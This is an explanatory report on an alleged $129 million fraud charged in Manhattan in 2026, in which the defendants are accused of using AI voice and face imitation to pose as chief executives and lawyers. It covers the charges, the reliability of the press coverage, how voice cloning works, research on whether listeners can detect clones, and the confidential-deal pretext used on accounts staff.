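# How the alleged $129 million Soall–Hazan–Sheetrit fraud used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers

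## The case against Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit

Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit are the defendants in a federal fraud case in Manhattan. Prosecutors allege that between 2024 and 2026 the three men and a group of unnamed co-conspirators used AI to imitate the voices, and sometimes the faces, of chief executives, and took more than $129 million from businesses in the United States and abroad. According to prosecutors, someone posing as the chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential deal, which did not exist, and refer the employee to an impostor posing as a lawyer at a large international firm. The false lawyer would then instruct the employee to wire money to an account that the group controlled, and the employee did so. Prosecutors announced the case on 5 November 2026 in the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged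 With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026).

The charges come in an indictment, a grand jury's formal accusation. Grand jurors hear the prosecution's evidence in private, without the defence, and decide whether there is probable cause to charge someone. No trial has yet tested the prosecutors' allegations, and the law presumes the three men innocent.

The scheme alleged against Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit is a familiar type of fraud, known as CEO fraud or fake president fraud, in which someone poses as a company's head to get an employee to send money. *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that it often began with an email in the chief executive's name, backed up by a phone or video call. The scheme also fits the FBI's broader category of business email compromise, which covers frauds that use a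 false or hijacked business identity to obtain a payment. That identity need not be a chief executive's. In another case from the Manhattan district, covered by the cybersecurity news site The Record, the defendants allegedly took over an ordinary employee's email account and set up a payment of around $2 million to that supposed employee.

### Dates, arrests and extradition

The alleged conduct ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to the indictment as reported in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026); the press release gives only the years. Spanish authorities arrested Soall on 17 June 2026 and Hazan on 5 August, and UK authorities arrested Sheetrit on 7 September. The case became public when prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 5 November. Federal rules let a magistrate judge keep an indictment secret until the defendant is in custody, which probably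 explains at least part of the delay.

When the indictment became public, American requests to extradite Soall and Hazan from Spain and Sheetrit from the United Kingdom were pending. Sheetrit is evidently the defendant "facing extradition from London" in Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*. No decision on any of the requests had come to light by early December 2026. A decision to extradite would reveal little about the strength of the prosecutors' case, because an extradition court decides whether the legal conditions for a transfer are met and leaves guilt to the trial.

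The defence has not yet commented publicly. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which could not determine whether Hazan had a lawyer.

### The seven counts

Each man faces the same seven counts. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a blog's summary of the press release, gives the fullest list. The maximum sentences on that list add up to 104 years in prison, which matches the maximum Greig (2026) reports in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI to help steal*.

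| Charge | Counts | Maximum per count | Maximum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Money laundering conspiracy | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Money laundering | 2 | 20 years | 40 years |
| All counts | 7 | | 104 years |

Other reports give figures that look inconsistent with this one. The ABC News article on the indictment gives a maximum of 20 years, which is correct for a single count. *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (McClallen, 2026) lists each charge once and omits that two of them have two counts each, so its list adds up to 82 years.

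The 104-year maximum is a poor guide to any likely sentence, because a judge can impose less than 20 years on each of the 20-year counts and let those terms run at the same time. Aggravated identity theft, however, carries a mandatory two years that run after any other prison term, according to a release from the same Manhattan office of the U.S. Department of Justice on an unrelated check-theft case. A conviction on one such count would therefore add two years to whatever sentence the judge imposed for the fraud.

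A defendant commits wire fraud by knowingly taking part in a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements that matter to the victim's decision, and using an interstate or international communication to carry it out. An unrelated indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), about money taken from people looking for a lawyer, follows the statute in listing "writings, signs, signals" along with pictures and sounds. The communications in that case were bank transfers, but a phone call in a false voice could also qualify.

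To prove conspiracy, prosecutors must show that at least two people agreed to commit the fraud and that the defendant knew the agreement's aim and joined to further it. The defendant need not have spoken to a victim or impersonated a chief executive himself. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a member of a conspiracy can also be guilty of reasonably foreseeable crimes that other members commit to advance it. Someone who only moved the money could therefore be convicted of fraud committed by the people who made the calls.

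Aggravated identity theft requires that a person knowingly use, possess or transfer another real person's "means of identification", without lawful authority, during certain other felonies, including wire fraud. A name can be a means of identification, as can biometric data such as a voice print. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed the offence to cases where the misuse of the identity is at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal. Padding a bill that happens to carry a patient's name is not enough. Posing as a particular chief executive to get a payment seems to fit the offence much more easily. Here too, a defendant who did not do the imitating can be liable under the *Pinkerton* rule or the federal aiding-and-abetting statute, which the Manhattan office cited alongside identity theft in the check-theft case.

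None of the seven counts is specific to AI. Prosecutors in California combined charges of wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ahmed Hossam Eldin Elbadawy*, a case against alleged members of a cybercriminal group that targeted large companies. To convict Soall, Hazan or Sheetrit of wire fraud, a jury would have to find a deliberate deception and a communication that furthered it, but not that the voice on the phone was synthetic. A guilty verdict could therefore leave unresolved how much AI contributed to the thefts.

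### Who allegedly did what

Prosecutors give Soall the clearest role in the deception, alleging that he mainly posed as lawyers from the United Kingdom, using a handwritten script. They accuse Hazan and Sheetrit chiefly of laundering the proceeds. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* notes that both men are also accused of other involvement, which it does not describe.

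Nobody has publicly named the person who impersonated the chief executives. The Associated Press, citing the indictment, attributes the impersonation to "the defendants" as a group. The release, which McClallen quotes at length, is even less specific and refers to the three men together with their co-conspirators. The voice on a given call could have belonged to Soall, Hazan, Sheetrit or someone whom prosecutors have not publicly identified. The same is true of whoever ran the software. Prosecutors may not need to settle this to prove a conspiracy, but it leaves a large gap in the public account of how the deception was done, because the impersonation was the part that relied most on AI.

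It is also unclear how far the use of AI extended to the false lawyers. Greig writes that the group used it to look and sound like them. One general sentence in the release supports this, since it covers both executives and attorneys. But in the step-by-step description that follows, prosecutors mention AI only for calls from the supposed chief executive, then add that the conspirators "also" impersonated the lawyers. That wording leaves open the possibility that they impersonated the lawyers without using AI.

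### "Super intelligence"

In their press release, prosecutors wrote that the defendants used "super intelligence", which they shortened to "SI". According to Bot Mutiny, the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't appear in the release. "Superintelligence" normally means an AI system far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking, and the allegations don't involve such a system. The technology at issue imitates a particular person's voice or image on a call, so the prosecutors' "SI" is best read as another name for AI.

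Most reporters made that substitution themselves without telling their readers. Jamie McDonald, the U.S. Attorney whose office brought the case, said that "SI technology offers tremendous potential". ABC News reported him as saying that AI technology "offers tremendous potential", starting the quotation just after the original term. Greig does much the same with McDonald's remark that the defendants "abused groundbreaking super intelligence technology", starting the quotation a few words later. McClallen's headline keeps the term but joins the two words as "Superintelligence", which could make readers think that criminals had something much stranger than a voice imitator.

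The grand jury's own term is harder to establish. ABC News and the Associated Press both write "AI" when they summarise the indictment, but this is weak evidence of which term it used, because both are paraphrasing and ABC News is known to have replaced the word used in the release.

### How reliable the public accounts are

The indictment carries the most weight, because it contains the charges that prosecutors will have to prove. Next is their press release, which is the best source for the arrest dates and the status of the extradition requests, since prosecutors are in a position to know both. But it is one side's summary of its own case, and it was not written very carefully. The opening paragraph gives the size of the fraud as "more than $100 million", while a later passage gives it as more than $129 million. In a statement, McDonald says the defendants deceived "corporate executives"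 into sending the money, but in the prosecutors' own account of the method, the executives were impersonated and other employees were deceived.

The most useful press reports draw directly on the indictment. These are the two ABC News pages and Edelson (2026), *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, which describes an attempt to defraud a New York investment firm in October 2024 that the firm's operations department stopped. Greig and The Jerusalem Post mostly restate the release. Li (2026), *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, uses the release and a Guardian story. McClallen's article has little original reporting, but it and Bot Mutiny are useful for checking what prosecutors wrote. All this coverage is based on two documents by the same prosecutors, so ten articles that agree on a fact are much weaker evidence than ten independent sources would be.

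Some of the articles also disagree with the documents. The Jerusalem Post dates Soall's arrest to 17 July and Hazan's to 7 September, but the release gives 17 June and 5 August. Sheetrit was arrested on 7 September, which suggests a copying error. Greig merges two of Hazan's alleged boasts about money laundering, so a sum he supposedly claimed for three years is spread over three decades. The Associated Press gives nicknames to "the trio", though the release lists aliases only for Soall and Hazan.

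A more serious discrepancy concerns the number of victims. Free Press Journal's *US Indicts 3 For Using AI Deepfakes To Impersonate CEOs & Lawyers* reports that the group defrauded thousands of companies. The Associated Press, citing the indictment, reports that it targeted thousands, and prosecutors itemise losses at six. A company that received a false email and ignored it was targeted but lost nothing, so the Associated Press version is the one to trust.

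## How a chief executive's voice and face can be imitated on a call

### What is known about the calls

Public accounts of the alleged phone and video calls agree that AI mimicked the chief executive's voice, but they are less clear about the face. Prosecutors refer in the release to the chief executive's "voice and/or image", and McClallen's account follows theirs closely. The Associated Press story on ABC News mentions the voice "and sometimes the image", and Edelson also writes that faces were used only in some cases. Many of the calls may therefore have been voice only. Nobody has published a count of the video calls or said which of the companies that lost money received one.

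*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the case as a deepfake fraud. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The label fits the allegations, but the article's subheading refers to a "deepfake voice and video scheme", which gives video more prominence than prosecutors do.

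How the imitation worked is not public. Bot Mutiny notes that prosecutors don't name a product in their release or explain how the voices and images were made. The Associated Press and ABC News, which both drew on the indictment, don't report a tool or method either. Prosecutors don't need that detail to prove fraud, but better evidence could emerge at a trial, such as a recording of a call, files from a seized computer, or a software company's records of who cloned whose voice.

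Several methods would fit what prosecutors allege. The simplest is a recording made in advance, which could deliver a greeting or a short instruction but not answer an unexpected question. To hold a conversation, an impostor needs software that generates speech during the call from either text or someone's live voice.

### Speech from text and speech from a live speaker

Voice cloning uses a model and recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. Chief executives are easy targets because many speak at length on earnings calls and in interviews. The model may not need much of this material. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) cloned the voices of 220 people, using two recorded responses from each person and a commercial service available for as little as $5 a month. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (*Voice clones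 sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025) used about four minutes of speech per person.

Both teams generated their clones from text, with a user supplying a sentence and the model speaking it in the chosen voice. The text doesn't specify pace, emphasis or where to breathe, so the model sets these using patterns in its training data and the sample of the target's speech. During a call, an operator could type each reply or choose from lines prepared earlier. A speech recogniser and a language model could also replace the operator by transcribing what the other person says and writing the replies. Nothing in the public accounts suggests the group automated its calls this way.

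Voice conversion changes a live speaker's voice into another person's while keeping the words and timing. The impostor talks into a microphone, and the employee hears something close to the chief executive's voice. Because a human is talking, the pauses, laughs and interruptions come at natural moments. But the conversion also keeps much of the impostor's accent and all of his phrasing, so he still has to imitate how the executive talks. For example, a British speaker whose converted voice has the pitch and timbre of an executive from Missouri may still pronounce words like a British speaker.

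### How voice conversion works

A typical voice-imitation system encodes the target's voice, extracts the words from the impostor's speech, and combines the two into new audio.

The software first cuts the impostor's speech into short overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how much energy each slice contains at different frequencies. These measurements, arranged in sequence, form a spectrogram, a chart of how the sound changes over time. The words and the speaker's voice are mixed together in this chart. A vowel has a recognisable pattern whoever says it, but the exact pattern depends on the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth.

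To capture the executive's voice, engineers use a neural network that turns a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. They train the network on recordings of many people, adjusting it until two recordings of the same person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. The closeness of two lists therefore indicates how alike the voices are, though the individual numbers usually have no simple meaning such as "deep" or "hoarse".

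Barrington and colleagues used an embedding of this kind for a different purpose, to find each speaker's closest match among the other people in their study. Their embedding had 192 numbers. They compared two lists, *a* and *b*, by treating them as arrows and calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The closest matches had an average similarity of 0.6. A conversion system is designed to produce output whose embedding is much more similar to the target's than that.

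Another network keeps the impostor's words but removes the traits that identify his voice. One method is to train it to recognise speech sounds, so that a "b" gives roughly the same output whoever pronounces it. Another is to force the speech through a bottleneck, a stage with too few numbers to hold much detail about the speaker's voice. Many systems also track the melody of the speech separately, shifting it to the executive's usual pitch while preserving the rises and falls that mark a question or a stressed word.

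A decoder then combines the words, the melody and the executive's embedding into a new spectrogram, which another network, called a vocoder, turns into sound. Engineers rarely have recordings of two people saying the same thing with exactly the same timing, but they can train the decoder on one person at a time. They split a recording into its words and its speaker embedding, and train the decoder to reconstruct the original from those parts. During a call, the software gives the decoder the impostor's words with the executive's embedding in place of the impostor's.

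The separation is imperfect. If too much of the impostor's voice gets through, the output sounds like a blend of two people. If the bottleneck is too tight, it also removes some of the speech, which blurs consonants or makes words indistinct.

### Why delay matters

The software has to convert the impostor's voice while they are still talking. It cannot convert a sound until it has received enough of it to analyse, and it usually does better if it also receives a little of what follows, because people shape each sound to prepare for the next. Waiting longer therefore tends to improve the voice but slows the conversation.

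People are sensitive to delays in conversation. Speakers typically leave about 200 milliseconds between turns. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms standards, considers a one-way delay of up to about 150 milliseconds unproblematic for most calls and advises network planners not to exceed 400. Suppose the network takes 100 milliseconds in each direction and the conversion software adds 300. An impostor who replies after a normal gap of 200 milliseconds will seem to the employee to have waited 700. After a silence that long, the employee may think the caller is hesitating, or may start speaking again and talk over the delayed reply.

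A delay of this size is still weak evidence of a fake, since poor connections and ordinary video calls cause the same delay. It also matters less when one person does most of the talking, as a chief executive giving instructions might. Typed replies are harder to disguise unless the operator has prepared answers to likely questions, because even a short sentence takes several seconds to type. Edelson reports that the group sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services before arranging a call. A prearranged call would have given the impostor time to prepare, whichever method he used.

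### How a live face replacement follows an actor

Live face replacement rests on a similar idea to voice conversion. The software keeps an actor's movements and changes whose face is making them.

In a face swap, the software finds the actor's face in each frame of video and locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these points and the image itself to estimate which way the head is turned and the facial expression. A neural network then draws the executive's face in the same position and with the same expression. The software fits it over the actor's face, adjusts the colour and lighting, and blends the edges. The actor's hair, neck and shoulders usually stay as they were, so the result is more convincing if the two people look broadly alike.

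Another method animates a picture of the executive. The software measures the actor's movements and moves the face in the picture to match, so the hair and clothes also come from the picture. This can work from very little material, but the model has to fill in whatever the picture does not show, such as the teeth or the far side of the head.

At 25 frames a second, the software has to deliver a finished frame every 40 milliseconds or the picture stutters. If the face is ready before the converted voice, the lips will move ahead of the words, so the software has to delay the video to match the sound. Quick head turns and hands passing in front of the face have traditionally caused visible errors, although newer models handle them better. The small, compressed picture on an ordinary video call hides some of the remaining errors.

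A moving face can also give a suspicious viewer more clues. Barrington and colleagues review earlier research in which people did no better than chance at telling real still portraits from AI-generated ones. Results for video of people talking were mixed. Some studies found accuracy only slightly above chance, while one that used political speeches found 80% or more, with lower accuracy when people had only the sound. Most viewers in that study knew the politicians well, and they were judging finished clips rather than talking to anyone, so the result may not carry over to a work call. But it is a reason for an impostor to prefer the phone if a voice is enough.

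### Whether listeners can tell

Experiments on cloned voices test two things that are easy to confuse: whether two recordings are of the same person, and whether a recording is of a real human at all. A synthetic voice might sound fully human but nothing like the chief executive, or it might be a recognisable imitation that sounds faintly mechanical. An impostor posing as someone the employee knows has to pass both tests, though an employee who has never thought about voice cloning may only consider whose voice it is.

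Barrington and colleagues played pairs of voice clips to 304 listeners recruited online and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The words in the two clips differed, and the listeners were not told that some voices might be AI-generated. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical (median) listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, the typical listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs. Random guessing would have produced that answer half the time.

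Listeners also heard pairs of real recordings from two different people, matched with the embedding so that the voices would be similar. The typical listener judged only 11% of those pairs to be one person, so a bias towards answering "same" cannot explain the 83% for clones. The gap between the two figures is a rough measure of what cloning adds to a merely similar voice. It does not account for a human mimic, who would deliberately copy the executive and might do considerably better than 11%. The clones were also imperfect, since only 27% of listeners accepted every pair containing one, while 59% accepted every genuine pair.

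Barrington and colleagues asked 300 different listeners to label single clips as real or AI-generated. Lavan and colleagues gave nearly the same task to three groups of 50 listeners in the UK. One group heard real voices and clones, another heard real voices and generic AI voices, which do not copy any particular person, and the third heard all three kinds. Accuracy in the table is the average of the percentage of real voices labeled correctly and the percentage of AI voices labeled correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

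| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices judged human | AI voices judged human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 67% | 39% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 62% | 58% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices | 50 | 81% | 41% | 70% |
| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds: clones | 50 | 72% | 70% | 51% |
| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds: generic AI voices | same 50 | 72% | 39% | 67% |

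Lavan and colleagues also calculated *d*′ ("d prime"), which measures how well listeners could tell real voices from AI voices, separately from any general tendency to answer "human". The formula is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of real voices that listeners judged human, *F* is the share of AI voices that they judged human, and *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A score of zero means that listeners could not tell the difference. For the group that heard only real voices and clones, the shares were 62% and 58%, so *d*′ was 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the group that heard all three kinds of voice, the score for clones was 0.13, which was just distinguishable from zero but far too small to be of practical use.

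Barrington's listeners were noticeably better at spotting clones than Lavan's, probably in part because of the recordings. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, and removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and artificial voices. Those sounds seem to have helped Barrington's listeners. All of them correctly identified the same six recordings, all real, in which the researchers noticed mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". Lavan's clones were also made from more source material.

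In earlier experiments that Barrington and colleagues cite, which used voices from less advanced systems, listeners were between 70% and 80% accurate. Lavan's team collected its data in October 2024, three months after the alleged conduct began, so convincing clones were cheaply available for nearly all of the period that the indictment covers. Later models have probably made clones harder for listeners to detect. The group could therefore have used a clone of this quality, but these findings are not evidence that it did, or that it generated speech from text as the researchers had.

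In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones, and 83% for clips that combined the two. They suggest that a suspicious listener should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. But the clones in that test were generated from transcripts of spontaneous speech, which are hard for a text-based model to read naturally. With voice conversion, the hesitations would come from a real person thinking of an answer, so the sound of a long answer might reveal much less. Its content could still expose an impostor who didn't know the company.

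### From the laboratory to the accounts department

The listeners in both studies had advantages over an employee on a work call. They knew that some of the voices were artificial and had nothing else to focus on. Both teams also planted spoken instructions among the recordings to check that the listeners were paying attention. An employee may be thinking about the deal, the deadline and the impression they are making on the head of the company. Barrington and colleagues expect people in real situations to be less attentive and therefore easier to fool.

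The warning also made listeners doubt real people. Barrington's listeners labelled about a third of the genuine recordings as AI. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in all three experiments, but listeners judged them human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices and only 62% of the time when they were clones. The listeners' judgements must therefore have depended partly on which other voices they heard.

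This makes it unrealistic to expect employees to be equally suspicious of every call. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 calls that appear to come from a chief executive is fake, and that an employee judges voices as well as Barrington's listeners did. The employee would wrongly suspect about 326 of the 999 genuine calls and would have a 61% chance of catching the fake one. Only around one in 540 suspected calls would be fake. An employee who acted on every doubt would almost always be challenging the real chief executive, and would soon have reason to stop doing so.

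Some of the evidence comes from listeners who had no warning, including those in Barrington's identity test, who accepted most of the clones. Lavan and colleagues asked two of their groups to rate how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded before telling them that any were artificial. On scales from 0 to 100, the clones averaged 59 for trustworthiness and the real voices 57, a difference that could easily be chance. For dominance, the clones averaged 49 and the real voices 44, a statistically significant difference. The clones don't seem to have put listeners off, and sounding slightly more dominant is unlikely to hurt someone impersonating a chief executive.

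Brief training may not help people much in telling real voices from AI-generated ones. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports an experiment in which listeners' brains began to respond differently to the two kinds of voice after a short course of training, but the listeners became no better at telling them apart.

Familiarity with the real voice is a more promising defence. The listeners in both sets of experiments were judging strangers, whereas an employee may know how the chief executive normally speaks. Lavan and colleagues note that in their other research, people's impressions of a clone of a familiar voice depended on how closely it resembled the original, which suggests that a poor copy would be less appealing. But an accounts clerk at a large company may know the chief executive only from an occasional company-wide meeting, and is even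 less likely to know an outside lawyer's voice, so a clone would not need to be as accurate to convince them.

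## The employees chosen and the story of a confidential deal

### Whom the group allegedly sought

The group often targeted accounting departments, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Edelson writes that it sought employees with authority to transfer large sums of company money, and Greig calls them "lower-level employees". These descriptions can all be true, because authority over payments doesn't closely follow rank. A payments manager several levels below the chief executive may release millions of dollars in an ordinary week.

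A finance director can usually move money too, but would be a riskier target for an impostor because companies rarely negotiate an acquisition without one. A finance director who had heard nothing about the deal would have good reason to doubt it. The ideal target can make the payment but wouldn't expect to know about the deal. This employee is also used to paying for things that other people decided to buy, and may hesitate to question the head of the company. *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Skadden, describes how scammers often begin by impersonating senior leaders, which takes advantage of hierarchy.

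The group began each fraud by choosing which employees to target, The Jerusalem Post reports, citing prosecutors. The public accounts don't explain how it chose them or got their contact details. Professional networking sites would have been an obvious place to look, since they list people by employer and job title. Many companies use one pattern for all their email addresses, so a name is often enough to work out the address.

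### Thousands of companies

The Associated Press, paraphrasing the indictment, reports that the group targeted thousands of companies. The story doesn't quote the indictment's wording for this claim or give a more exact number, and Bot Mutiny's detailed summary of the press release gives no figure for targets. It is also unclear what a company had to receive to count as a target.

If the claim is right, nearly all the attempts failed. The smallest of the six losses that prosecutors list is about $2.7 million. If no company that paid lost less than that, the $129 million total came from at most about 48 companies, which is 2.4% of 2,000, the smallest number that "thousands" can reasonably mean. Smaller unlisted losses would raise the percentage, but it would probably still be low.

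One person could have emailed all 2,000 companies. Over the 20 months of the alleged conduct, that is 100 companies a month, or about five each working day. Calls take more effort, because an impostor needs recordings of each chief executive and time to talk to each employee. The group could have called only the employees who replied to an email. Prosecutors haven't said it did, but this would explain how a scheme that depended on conversation could have had so many targets.

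### From the first message to the call

The scheme often began with an email asking the employee to help with a confidential financial transaction, according to the Associated Press. The group would also arrange a phone or video call with the supposed chief executive. Before the call, it sometimes sent messages through an electronic signature service, and Edelson gives DocuSign as an example.

Other accounts, including McClallen's and ABC News's own article on the indictment, go from the request for help to the calls without mentioning an email. In the fuller version, the employee could read the request before hearing the cloned voice. Someone who read only the shorter accounts could think the call came without warning.

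An impostor can send an email in the chief executive's name by putting that name on an unrelated account, registering a web address that differs from the company's by one letter, or breaking into the executive's real mailbox. The last is the hardest to detect because the address is genuine. The method the group used is not public.

Fraudsters can also use an electronic signature service to reach employees. A user uploads a document and enters the recipient's name and email address, and the service emails the recipient a link to open and sign it. Because the email comes from the service, it can pass the technical checks that mail systems use to detect forged senders, but those checks don't establish that the account holder is the person named in the request. A signature request also fits a story about a business deal, since people use these services to sign contracts.

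The call, which the impostors had arranged themselves, then gave the employee an apparent reason to trust the message. Someone who doubted an email from the chief executive might well want to speak to them, and the employee now appeared to be doing so. A call-back check, which confirms a request through contact details obtained independently of the requester, would have reached the real executive.

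Impostors have also combined written messages and synthetic speech for other purposes. Skadden describes a May 2025 FBI warning about people who posed as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. They sent their targets malicious links, presented as a way to move to a secure platform. In both cases, the impostors disguised a dangerous step as a security measure. In the alleged scheme against companies, a nondisclosure agreement could serve as that disguise.

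### The attempt on a New York investment firm

The attempt that reporters have described in most detail failed. In October 2024, an employee at a major New York investment firm received a message that appeared to come from the chief executive. Edelson quotes its first line: "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on." The message then said that the companies involved required the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

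The employee was also told to contact a lawyer at a prominent law firm who was supposedly handling the transaction, but this was another impostor. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, which the company's operations department stopped at the last moment. The sum was close to the smallest losses prosecutors list, so the group does not seem to have been testing its method with a small payment.

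The quoted lines contain no company name, amount or date, so an impostor could send them unchanged to almost any business and work out the details only if someone replied. The nondisclosure agreement makes the vagueness seem normal, since an employee would expect to sign it before learning more. Signing is also a small request, and people who agree to one are often somewhat more willing to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. It is not public whether the employee signed the agreement or whether it came through DocuSign.

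Edelson's account of the attempt describes the message and then the lawyer, but no call from the supposed chief executive. This may be an omission, because the article later describes such calls as part of the group's general method. If there was no call, the group used only a written message and a false lawyer to persuade an employee to authorise $2.85 million, possibly without using AI. The best-documented attempt is therefore poor evidence that a cloned voice was necessary.

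It is also unclear what alarmed the operations department. At an investment firm, this department typically handles payments and settles trades after other staff have approved them. Someone there may have noticed that the payee was new, questioned the missing paperwork, or asked the real chief executive. If a routine check on new payees caught the transfer, it would probably have done so however convincing the impostors were, and the firm relied less on luck than if a colleague had happened to find the story odd.

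The attempt may matter to the case even though the firm kept its money. Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money even if they fail, and prosecutors can generally bring a case in any district that one of the communications came from, passed through or reached. None of the six companies whose losses prosecutors list has its headquarters in New York, so the message to the investment firm may be part of the reason the case is in Manhattan. Payments through New York banks could also connect the case to the district.

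### Why a secret deal is a useful story

A pretext is the invented story that gives the employee a reason to pay. Prosecutors call this one a "confidential financial transaction", and the October message refers to a deal involving several companies. The public accounts don't specify that the deal was an acquisition, but that is the most natural reading of the message, and an acquisition would suit an impostor well.

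Real acquisitions are kept secret partly because anyone who learns of an offer early can make money by buying shares before the news comes out. A buyer usually offers more than the market price for a listed company, so the share price tends to jump on the announcement. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), alleges in a complaint that a corporate lawyer took confidential information about roughly a dozen impending transactions from the law firms where the lawyer worked and passed it to others. In a criminal case in Boston, which may overlap with the regulator's, the US Department of Justice charged 30 people over an alleged decade-long insider trading scheme that used stolen information on nearly 30 deals.

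To prevent such leaks, companies and their advisers tell as few people as possible, refer to deals by code names and use nondisclosure agreements. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, companies with listed shares must also keep a list of everyone who has inside information and take reasonable steps to get each of them to acknowledge their legal duties in writing. An employee who has to sign something before hearing about a deal may therefore be following normal procedure. Private companies also keep deals quiet, often because they don't want to unsettle staff or alert competitors.

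This background makes a large payment to an unfamiliar payee look reasonable, since the company is supposedly buying a business and has never dealt with the payee before. Because hardly anyone else is supposed to know about the deal, it also seems reasonable that the chief executive is writing to someone in accounts and that colleagues have never heard of it.

An employee who receives a strange payment request can normally ask colleagues about it, and if nobody recognises the payment, that is a warning. But most colleagues would know nothing about a secret deal whether it was real or invented, so asking them reveals very little. The employee has to rely on the few people who are supposed to know, in this story the chief executive and the lawyer, and the group was allegedly impersonating both. Voice imitation is therefore more useful with this pretext than with most others, because it lets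 an impostor fake the confirmation an employee would most want.

The story has weak points. In a real acquisition, the buyer usually pays most of the price at closing, after both sides have signed the contract and, if the company is listed, after the deal has been announced. Companies make some payments earlier, such as deposits and advisers' fees, but these normally involve finance and legal staff and leave a record of who approved them. An employee who knew this might ask why the chief executive had bypassed the finance director. But many accounts staff have never worked on an acquisition, so they would have nothing to compare the request with.

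### False invoices and changed supplier accounts

Other payment frauds use stories that fit a company's routine. An impostor may send a false invoice for goods or services the company never received. An impostor may also pose as a genuine supplier and ask the company to send future payments, which it may really owe that supplier, to a different bank account.

| | Secret deal | False invoice | Changed supplier account |
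|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent source of the request | Chief executive, then a lawyer | A supplier | A supplier the company already uses |
| Payee in the company's records | Usually absent | Absent or similar to a real one | Present, with different bank details |
| What limits the amount | What a deal might plausibly cost | What the company normally buys | What the company owes the supplier |
| Records that might expose it | Approvals for the deal, if the employee can see them | Orders and delivery records | The supplier's earlier bank details |
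| People who might expose it | The real chief executive or finance director | Whoever supposedly placed the order | The supplier's usual contact |

A clerk who handles hundreds of invoices a month may pay a false one without much thought, and the impostor may never have to speak to anyone. But the invoice has to pass checks designed for that kind of payment, such as comparison with an order and a delivery note. A secret deal avoids those checks because there is no order or delivery to compare. It also allows for a much larger sum than many suppliers could plausibly request. However, the impostor has to persuade a particular person to do something unusual, which is much harder to do with a single document.

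A hijacked mailbox can reduce the need for a cover story. The Record's description of the $2 million payment in the separate Manhattan case mentions no secret deal. The employee's real email account presumably made the request more believable.

### No reported deadlines or threats

Warnings about CEO fraud often tell staff to be suspicious of urgent requests, but the public accounts of this case don't mention a deadline or a threat to punish an employee who refused or delayed. Bot Mutiny's summary of the press release is detailed enough to include the title of a handwritten script, but it doesn't mention time pressure. The Associated Press and ABC News don't report any either. The group may still have hurried people, and recordings or messages could show this at a trial, but other fraudsters' use of urgency isn't evidence that this group used it.

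The alleged method may not have needed much urgency, because a promise of confidentiality discourages an employee from consulting colleagues even without a tight deadline. The steps in the October 2024 attempt also suggest that the employee was not expected to act in a moment of panic. Before authorising the transfer, the employee had to read a message, consider a nondisclosure agreement and contact a lawyer, and could have stopped at any of these steps to ask the real chief executive.

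## The false lawyer and the demand for secrecy

Li divides the alleged scheme into two stages, the first led by the false chief executive and the second by the false lawyer. The false executive brought the employee into the deal, but the false lawyer apparently gave the payment instruction.

Using both a false executive and a false lawyer would have had practical advantages. Fraud training often warns staff about a chief executive who suddenly asks for a transfer to a new account, but this impostor asked for help with a confidential deal. The impostor could also keep the call short and refer difficult questions to the lawyer, which would limit how long anyone had to imitate a particular executive. If the fraud worked as prosecutors describe, the employee trusted an AI-imitated voice, but the request for money may have come from a man reading a handwritten script.

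An employee may have dealt with more than one false lawyer. Bot Mutiny, summarising the press release, refers to "lawyers", one of whom eventually gave the payment instruction. None of the coverage explains how the employee got their contact details. The details almost certainly came from the impostors, because a phone number from a real firm's website would have reached the real firm.

### The "Lawyer Call" script

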